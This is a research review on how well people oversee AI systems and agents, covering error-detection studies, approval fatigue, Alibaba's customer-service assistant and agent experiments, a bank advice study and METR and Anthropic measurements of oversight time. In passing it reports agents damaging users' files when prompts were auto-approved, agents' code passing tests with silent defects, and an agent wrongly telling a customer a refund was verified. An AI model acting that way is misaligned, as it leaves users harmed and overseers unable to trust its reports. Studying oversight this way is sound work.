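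Real errors are harder to count than planted ones. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents on three laboratory experiments. The human caught 12% of the subordinate agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These rates aren't comparable with the other rates in this section, because the agents also checked each other and often found an error first. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical sense.

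| Study | Who checked what | How often the AI was wrong | Errors caught | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers, figures from company reports | 4 of 7 scored figures | 31% to 82%, by type of error | Random groups with different instructions and pay |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, an agent's code | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silently | 39% of silent defects fixed | The same people on correct and visibly failing code |
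| *EduPanel* | Experts, ratings of teaching videos | Planted errors among correct ratings | 44% | The same experts on correct ratings |
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | One human in a team of agents, laboratory work | Errors the agents really made | 12% to 26% | The agents' own checks |

In the two experiments with a known error rate, the AI was wrong more than half the time, and few employers would keep such a system. People probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, for the reasons in the worked example.

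### Why people miss errors

People sometimes defer to a judgement because they believe it came from AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts the same student work with the same deliberately wrong score, but told some that a person had set the score and others that an AI had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed it came from AI. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so this is good experimental evidence of over-reliance.

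In other experiments, people followed bad AI advice, but the results don't explain why. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give patients a fictitious drug after an AI had wrongly classified the patients as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians followed the classification even though the available information contradicted it. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians didn't notice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Participants in both studies may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have been unable to see the problem. Employers need to know which, because warning people about over-reliance won't help those who can't recognise discrimination in a list of recommendations.

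The evidence that people miss more when errors are rare also comes from experiments, but the clearest evidence predates modern AI. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, whatever they are monitoring.

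There is only slight evidence of the same effect with AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive because only six people faced the second situation. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three figures either all correct or all incorrect. Ten screens may be too few for attention to fade. Over months, loss of skill may add to the problem, as with a cancer specialist who admitted "I approve too quickly" in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026).

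Most of the evidence here on time pressure is anecdotal. Software practitioners said in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that they sometimes skipped reviews when they were in a hurry. Participants in the coding experiment averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but fixing a defect itself takes time. Neither finding shows whether people would catch more errors if an employer gave them longer. However, Beck and colleagues cite earlier research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

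There is better evidence that people miss errors because wrong answers look right. In the coding experiment, people readily identified code that failed its checks but missed most of the defects that passed them, although the same people did both kinds of task in a varied order. The emissions workers likewise caught obvious slips far more often than plausible figures that broke a rule. Both experiments show that visible signs of failure help people catch errors, but neither isolates the effect of fluent writing, which would require giving people the same error in polished and clumsy prose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

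Some missed errors have little to do with motivation. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents that edit files or run commands often stop to ask for permission. Users who face many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues, among others, call this approval fatigue. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews and incident reports. None of these studies randomly varied the number of requests to measure how many bad ones users approved.

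*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, approval was automatic. Some users had switched on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent do anything without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code inside the script. A few reports had both problems.

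The automatic approvals are a different failure from a missed error, since nobody looked at the action. They may still result from fatigue, if users turned the prompts off because there were too many. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file a report when it goes well.

Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but not when a prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older security research in which few people read or understood the permission screens they accepted. An agent's steps can also be harmless individually but harmful in combination, so even a user who reads every prompt may approve a harmful combination.

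Fatigue also makes approval records less reliable. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust.

### Rejecting output that was right

Overriding a correct output also lowers performance, and an accurate AI produces many more correct outputs than wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point affects 19 times as many outputs as raising the detection rate by one point.

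In one of the emissions tables, the supposed AI's figure for the technology company BlackBerry was correct, but workers could see this only if they knew that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Most workers (79%) overrode the figure, presumably believing that they had caught an error.

Beck and colleagues also required a random half of the workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject a figure without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

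AI systems that check other AI systems can also reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, always showing them the evidence of any error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, so an employer who tracked only detection rates would have rated all of them as nearly perfect. But the strictest model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of how the recommending AI had supposedly checked its work. The account had little effect on two more advanced models.

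Much of the early evidence on both kinds of mistake comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Showing them an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. The same shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their opinions were independent.

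Bernstein and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists can also make the opposite mistake of following bad advice. In their small pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed more lung cancers when an AI wrongly reported finding nothing than when they had no AI. These results are compatible, since a doctor can ignore good advice on one patient and follow bad advice on the next. It is also hard to predict who will make which mistake. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience, specialty nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

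### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

An explanation helps an overseer if it makes wrong output easier to tell from right output, but many explanations only make the output more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations have had limited effects and do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

Agents often come with a log of the steps they took. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read such logs missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Saving time is useful, but the added confidence is worrying given how confident the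 programmers were about the defects they had missed.

Benk and Miller (2026) propose using signal detection theory to evaluate such designs, because a display can make people more willing to accept AI output without helping them judge it. Testing people only on wrong outputs would not reveal this, nor would asking them whether the explanation was helpful.

Confidence scores have a better record, at least when they are accurate. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants classified statements as true or false, with and without the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. The same people were significantly more accurate with the estimates than without any help. A simpler version with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well.

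Even so, people did worse than the AI alone on the statements where the AI was most confident, because they didn't follow it closely enough. A confidence score can therefore be more useful for deciding which cases to send to a person than for advising that person on every case.

### When a person adds nothing

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work. The person can take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The third is very hard to achieve when the AI is accurate.

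In the worked example, when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the overseer flags 130 outputs, of which the AI got 95 (73%) right. Redoing all 130 improves on the AI only if the overseer gets more than 73% of them right. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, it got 93% of the flagged outputs right, so the overseer has to get more than 93% right. An overseer who gets 85% of redone outputs right would add about 15 correct outputs at the 5% error rate but lose about nine at the 1% rate. Oversight could still be worthwhile at the 1% rate if a missed error does far more damage than a needless change.

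Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people were better than the AI and reduce it where the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. This average covers many kinds of task and many AI systems that are now old, so it is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Newer AI doesn't automatically make the combination better than people alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied teams checking whether social science research can be reproduced, and their main finding is the paper's title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*.

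Researchers have since moved from asking whether people and AI should work together to asking which of them should handle which case. Results from the 2023 radiology experiment already favoured giving each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues then tested the idea directly in fact-checking. They estimated how accurate people would be at each level of AI confidence, used this to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, and ran all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided those where it was uncertain. Showing people the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases barely improved accuracy.

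The AI in that experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still gave people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. But the estimated gain in accuracy over letting the AI decide everything had almost disappeared for this task.

Fact-checking from a database is a favourable case for AI, because the person seldom knows anything about the statement that the AI doesn't. The radiologists did improve when they received contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. A claims handler who can telephone the customer can also get information the AI lacks, but a handler who has only the AI's summary can add very little if the system is accurate.

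## What happens to output when a worker supervises an AI agent instead of using an AI assistant?

A worker who switches from using an AI assistant to supervising an AI agent goes from doing the work with AI help to overseeing the AI as it does the work. In 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomised experiment on each arrangement with customer service chat workers on Taobao, its online marketplace. With the assistant, workers became slightly faster and their ratings rose a little. With the agent, chats were shorter still, but customers rated them much lower.

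### Drafts that the worker could ignore

For four weeks from late January 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer service workers and withheld it from 3,045 others. All had less than a year's experience and handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems, usually in two or three chats at once. The assistant drafted one message that identified the customer's problem and another that proposed a solution. Workers could send each draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

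*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, but cut the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points on a scale of one to five. Customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often with or without the assistant. The overall gains were probably small because Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same. The assistant could help a worker find the right procedure sooner, but the worker still couldn't give a refund that the rules didn't allow.

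Having the assistant had small effects partly because workers used its drafts in only about a fifth of their chats, and almost 18% of workers never used them. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.184 points. This estimate applies to workers who took up the assistant when Alibaba offered it, and it relies on the assumption that seeing the drafts had no effect on workers who ignored them.

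Workers don't seem to have screened the drafts very closely. Those with the lowest earlier ratings used the draft in 40.4% of chats where its diagnosis matched the category they finally recorded, and in 37.0% of chats where it didn't. The gap was similarly narrow among the best workers. The measure is rough, because it counts some vague drafts as mismatches and workers may have corrected a wrong draft before sending it. Customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures when the worker used the assistant. That saved customers effort but left workers with less evidence to check the AI's diagnosis against.

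### Gains for weaker workers, losses for the best

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The table shows the estimated effects of access to the assistant and how much the average rating of the workers who had it actually changed.

| Earlier ratings | Chats in which workers used a draft | Effect on chat length | Effect on rating | Actual change in rating |
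|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −5.7% | +0.81 | +0.80 |
| Second | 25.3% | No clear change | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Middle | 21.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | No clear change | No clear change | +0.03 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | No clear change | −0.28 | −0.16 |

In the highest fifth, repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted a way of working that already suited these workers, though they describe the evidence as consistent with this explanation, not proof of it. When these workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other open chats, answered more slowly in the later stages, and more often had customers return within ten minutes. The researchers found little sign of other explanations. The best workers didn't receive worse drafts, rely on them more, take longer to decide about them or have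 more chats open.

Part of the pattern would probably have appeared without any AI. The average worker had about 37 ratings in the four weeks that determined the groups, and ratings vary so much that chance would typically move such an average by about 0.3 points. Some workers were placed in the lowest fifth after a bad month and others in the highest after a good one, and the average ratings of both would tend to move back towards the middle. Comparing each fifth with control workers from the same fifth would remove this effect, but the regression appears to adjust all the fifths for a single common trend, and its estimates stay fairly close to the actual changes in the last column.

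The gain for the bottom group and the loss for the top group are therefore probably both smaller than they look. The gain is easier to believe, because a study of technical support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) also found that AI suggestions helped less skilled workers most. The evidence for the loss is weaker. Repeat contacts are less affected by the problem than ratings, since the researchers didn't use them to form the groups, but the rise in repeat contacts was small, at under one percentage point.

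### Supervising an agent that talks to customers

By August 2024 Alibaba had an AI agent that dealt with customers directly. It identified the problem, asked questions and carried out the company's standard procedure. Two monitoring programs ran alongside it. One checked for signs of frustration, the other for requests that the agent couldn't handle, and either could hand the chat to a worker. The worker could also watch the chat and take it over at any time, and after a takeover the worker finished the chat.

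*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI agent on standardised chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before.

| | Chats the agent could take | The workers' other chats | All chats |
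|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Rating | −0.412 | +0.091 | No clear change |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper reports that duration fell by 16.8% for the agent's chats and 3.2% overall, but these figures are log differences, which the table converts into ordinary percentages.

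The agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved. In the main analysis, repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points in the chats the agent could take, but this was not statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

About two-thirds of the overall time saving came from chats that the agent took no part in. Wang and colleagues attribute this to attention. Supervisors switched away from their own chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, presumably because the agent was doing some of their other work. Pay may also have influenced where their attention went. Alibaba paid workers a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for their own chats, but paid by volume for chats the agent could take. Both groups worked on these terms, so pay alone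 can't explain why the supervisors did better, but it gave them a reason to focus any spare attention on their own chats.

The size of this benefit is still puzzling. Over the 17 days, each worker supervised the agent in about 38 chats and, at the usual pace, would have handled more than 500 others. Workers also had to finish almost two-thirds of the agent's chats themselves. That seems like too little relief to improve hundreds of other conversations, so the result needs to be replicated before employers rely on it.

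These figures also measure how long customers spent in a chat, rather than how much labour went into it. Supervisors had about as many chats open at once as the control workers did. If that number stays constant and each chat ends 3% sooner, a worker can finish about 3% more chats an hour. That productivity gain would be modest, and much smaller than the time saved on the agent's own chats might suggest.

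The difference between the two experiments' results is not a reliable measure of the effect of moving from an assistant to an agent, because the experiments involved different workers, months, AI systems and types of chat. Over three-quarters of the chats in the first experiment concerned refunds, while more than half of the chats that the agent took in the second concerned payments. However, Alibaba had released the assistant to all its workers in February, so the second experiment's control group may well have been using it in August. If so, the second experiment comes close to directly comparing supervising an agent with working with an assistant, at least for simple chats.

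### What happened after a takeover

Wang and colleagues sorted the supervised chats by whether a takeover happened and what started it. They matched each supervised chat with one that a control worker had handled from the beginning. The paired chats involved the same kind of problem, first messages of similar mood and urgency, and customers and workers with similar histories.

| How the chat went | Share | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
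|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed it over for a technical reason | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed it over because of frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

As before, the durations are ordinary percentages; the paper's figure for technical handovers is 19.1%.

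In technical handovers, where a worker took over because the agent couldn't deal with a request, customers ended up about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. But the chats took longer, because the time the agent had already spent didn't save the worker any.

In a sample chat from the paper, a customer complains about receiving a refund of 598 for a purchase that cost 653. The agent replies that it has verified the refund and that there is no issue. When the customer questions this, a worker takes over, finds that the customer hadn't claimed back a service fee, and refunds the rest. The agent had followed the procedure but checked the wrong thing, much like the coding agents whose work passed its tests despite a silent defect.

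The chats that nobody took over account for roughly two-thirds of the decline in ratings, when each group is weighted by its share of chats. They were about a third of the total, and their ratings fell almost as far as those from frustrated customers. Yet customers in the chats that nobody took over were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the agent communicated, not what it achieved. If that is right, better failure alerts would not prevent most of the decline, because these chats had no failure to detect.

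A current agent would probably hand over far fewer chats than this 2024 agent did. That would save more labour, but more customers would never reach a person. It is unclear whether they would still mind, since a newer agent may also be more pleasant to talk to.

Even with matching, these comparisons are less reliable than a randomised experiment. The chats that software handed over because of frustration include only customers who became visibly frustrated. Their counterparts in the control group started out in a similar mood, but many may have stayed calm throughout. Some of the 0.928-point gap therefore comes from comparing chats that went badly with chats in general. The chats without a takeover have the opposite bias, because the sorting removed those that ran into trouble. All the comparisons are also with chats that a person handled from the start, so they can't show how much better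 or worse a takeover was than letting the agent carry on.

### Why frustrated customers were hard to win back

Workers seem to have tried less hard with customers whom the software had flagged as frustrated. After taking over these chats, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten in other takeovers. A language model rated the transcripts, and workers were scored as proactive in 44% of these chats, compared with 57% or 58% of the others. They also scored lower on asking for information and on the strength of their solutions. They showed as much empathy as in other takeovers.

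Wang and colleagues connect this with learned helplessness, the passivity of people who have come to believe that nothing they do will matter. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who worked on both Alibaba experiments, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how difficult it is to reverse a bad experience.

Ordinary incentives could also explain this behaviour. An angry customer makes a repair harder and less likely to succeed, so under the economic model of checking, workers would put in less effort. Alibaba also paid for these chats by volume, so a worker had little to gain from a long attempt at rescue. If workers have learned to feel helpless, training and evidence of successful rescues might help, but if rescues aren't worth the effort to them, the employer needs to reward them.

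The drop in effort is also modest, and some of it may only reflect timing, since these takeovers came late in the chat, when there may have been less left to say. Workers accounted for only 43% of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% in technical handovers, but a worker who joins late will have a smaller share even with the same effort. Their average reply took about 21 seconds, roughly the same as the 20 seconds in technical handovers. A tenth fewer messages is unlikely to explain most of a gap of nearly a full rating point.

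### Would it help to step in earlier?

Customers came back less often and gave higher ratings when workers took over from the AI agent unprompted than when software had flagged the customer as frustrated. This supports intervening early, because workers who took over unprompted usually did so early, while the customer was only moderately annoyed. The software tended to alert workers later, after several fruitless exchanges.

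The difference in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is too large to be due to chance. The difference in ratings, −0.524 versus −0.928, could be due to chance because each estimate is based on fewer than 450 ratings. Workers also chose which chats to take over, and they may have picked the ones that looked easiest to save. If so, forcing earlier takeovers in the remaining chats would help less than the comparison suggests.

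Lowering the software's threshold for a handover would catch frustration sooner but also interrupt more chats that were going well. Chats without a takeover took about half as long as chats with a person, so each needless interruption loses much of the time the agent would have saved. Alibaba could measure this trade-off by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover. That would also remove the problem of workers choosing their own cases.

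A simple rule could improve the timing of handovers without software that reads emotions. It would bring in a worker whenever a customer disputes the agent's answer, however politely. In the refund chat, the worker took over at that point.

### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

An employer could have some workers only supervise agents while others handle their own customers. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice trouble earlier and step in faster, because they would have no chats of their own to distract them. But they would take over one failed conversation after another. "They will need to deal with negative customer emotions all the time," Lu says. She suggests giving them extra training, incentives and recognition. Specialists might also lose touch with ordinary work, and so lose some of the skill they need to rescue a chat.

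Workers in mixed roles keep up that skill and get a break from angry customers. In Alibaba's experiment, their other chats also improved. But a supervisor in the middle of another conversation may not notice an agent going wrong until the alarm sounds.

The experiment can't show whether mixed or separate roles work better, because all its supervisors had mixed roles. The improvement in their other chats isn't clearly a reason to mix roles, because a worker who never supervises has no agent to monitor and might give customers even more attention. Each worker supervised only about 38 chats in 17 days, which left little chance to become good at supervising, so their results are a poor guide to how a full-time supervisor would do.

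The choice between mixed and specialised roles probably depends on how much work the agent can take and how it fails. When the agent handles one chat in 17, as it did here, workers can easily supervise it alongside their other work. If it handled most chats, workers would have fewer of their own, and the mixed role would start to resemble the specialised one. Specialists make most sense where frustration is common and intervening late does a lot of harm. They are less necessary where most handovers are technical, because workers in mixed roles managed those without any loss of quality.

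Removing the supervisors altogether is also risky. According to the Tuck School of Business, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service workers with AI in 2024, then brought people back after the AI struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations.

### When a banker has the final say

Taobao's customers seem to have cared about how they were treated as well as whether their problem was solved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks that separates the quality of a service from customers' response to the person providing it. The experiment studied advice on whether to invest in personal loans. An AI assisted the banker, who had the final say over the advice.

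Researchers trained an AI to predict whether borrowers would repay, and it correctly predicted the outcome of about 73% of past loans. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and again after seeing the AI's risk rating. The researchers paid them for accuracy and withheld the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, so that the bankers couldn't simply copy it. The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases.

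On average, the bankers' final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, though, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two, so it doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

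In the second stage, the researchers invited customers at two branches to invest money that the study provided. Each customer made a first decision on ten loans, received advice and then decided again. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker's AI-assisted advice but was told only that it came from a banker.

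Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had worked on it than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Whether they knew that the banker had used AI made no significant difference, which is some evidence that they didn't expect better advice from a banker with AI than from a banker alone. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people trust the advice emotionally but didn't convince them that it was more accurate. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, calls this "decision comfort".

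The bankers had changed some of the advice, so customers in different groups didn't always see the same recommendations and risk ratings. The AI's and the bankers' versions differed on two of the ten recommendations and six of the risk ratings. Yang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and they also found consistent results in the online experiment, where everyone received identical advice.

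Customers in the experiment earned more by following the banker's advice more closely because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. If the AI had been wrong more often, the same trust would have cost them money. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a person's involvement can reduce customers' resistance to AI advice "for better or worse". A bank that measured only how many customers took the advice would see a benefit from its bankers even if they approved everything the AI produced.

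## How much working time does oversight take?

A banker who approves everything an AI recommends spends almost no time on oversight, while one who reviews every recommendation may spend longer than the AI saved. To find out whether AI saves time overall, an employer has to subtract the work it creates:

net time saved = time saved in production − prompting − waiting − checking − correcting − colleagues' time spent on errors that got through

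Waiting counts only if the worker can't use the time for something else.

Suppose a report takes 100 minutes to write without AI and 40 minutes with it. One draft in five contains a serious error. A worker who checks the drafts finds half of these errors and spends an hour fixing each one. Each error that gets through takes up five hours of colleagues' time in total. The table shows the average number of minutes per report.

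| | Worker checks the draft | Worker sends it unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in production | 60 | 60 |
| Prompting and waiting | −9 | −9 |
| Checking | −15 | 0 |
| Correcting | −6 | 0 |
| **Saved by the worker** | **30** | **51** |
| Colleagues' time on errors | −30 | −60 |
| **Net time saved** | **0** | **−9** |

Errors that reach colleagues affect the result most, because they take up as much time as all the other terms combined. If the AI made half as many errors, each checked report would save 18 minutes. Halving the time spent prompting and waiting would save only 4.5 minutes. A worker who timed only their own work would conclude that checking wastes 21 minutes, even though the office loses time when reports go unchecked.

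### What METR measured in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed measurements come from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

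The researchers also analysed 84 hours of screen recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting or sitting idle. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI.

On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and five of waiting. The conversion is rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks. Even so, a modest reduction in production time would have offset that much oversight. But the other 103 minutes, including prompting, were about as long as the whole job would have taken by hand. Unreliable AI was probably part of the reason. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, so they also spent time prompting for, waiting for and looking at output that gave them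 no usable code.

These developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long outdated, on code they knew extremely well. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, but the plausible range ran from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more.

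METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the tasks where AI saves the most time.

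A later METR experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. Because the pilot compares two AI models, it can't show how much time either saves over working by hand, but it suggests that a better model can sharply reduce the human time a task needs, including whatever part of that time goes into oversight.

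### Supervising several agents at once

Some developers in METR's follow-up found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer who starts an agent at ten o'clock, answers email and accepts its code at eleven could reasonably record the full hour or only the ten minutes spent on the task. If several agents ran at once, recording the full hour for each would count the same hour several times.

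The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how often they need attention and for how long. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes, then needs five minutes of a person's time. One person can keep five such agents busy. If faster agents work for only ten minutes between requests, the same person can keep only three busy. In both cases the person handles 12 requests an hour, so the faster agents don't increase output unless they also get more done per request or are quicker to check. This calculation is optimistic because it ignores the time people lose when they switch between tasks.

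Some evidence suggests that working with several agents saves time. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. It used an AI judge to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time staff actually spent, and running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures.

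METR's researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. One reason, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has used a similar method, is that some code would have been too expensive to write without AI, so the time it would have taken by hand doesn't count as time saved.

### What rose from 10% to 22% at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has organised much of its own work around AI agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards what they call "meta-work", such as building tools to track agents and monitoring what they do. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.

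The percentages refer to sessions, not working hours. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that an automatic classifier judged a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It looked for sessions in which employees did one of these things instead of the task itself:

- writing reusable instructions, known as skills, for Claude
- planning or reviewing for other agents
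- building dashboards and monitoring for agents
- documenting how to work

A two-minute session therefore counts as much as a two-hour one. Under this definition, an engineer who asks Claude for code and then checks it is probably counted as doing ordinary work, and any checking outside Claude isn't included. The share of working time spent on oversight could be well above or below 22%. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, treats the figure as an estimate of time, which is an easy mistake to make. Hochstein also reports that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

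The increase is too large to be due to sampling error, though the classifier will make mistakes because it is given only one line per chat. The total amount of meta-work probably grew faster than its share, because employees were also using agents much more. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

The agent spent about 80% of these sessions waiting for a person, whereas in METR's 2025 trial, developers spent time waiting for AI. But an idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, and Hochstein points out that the study of these sessions doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

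The interruptions may matter more. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes one employee's description. An engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Even trivial requests take time because the engineer has to look at each one to find out whether it is important.

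### More output than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would take, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
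| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

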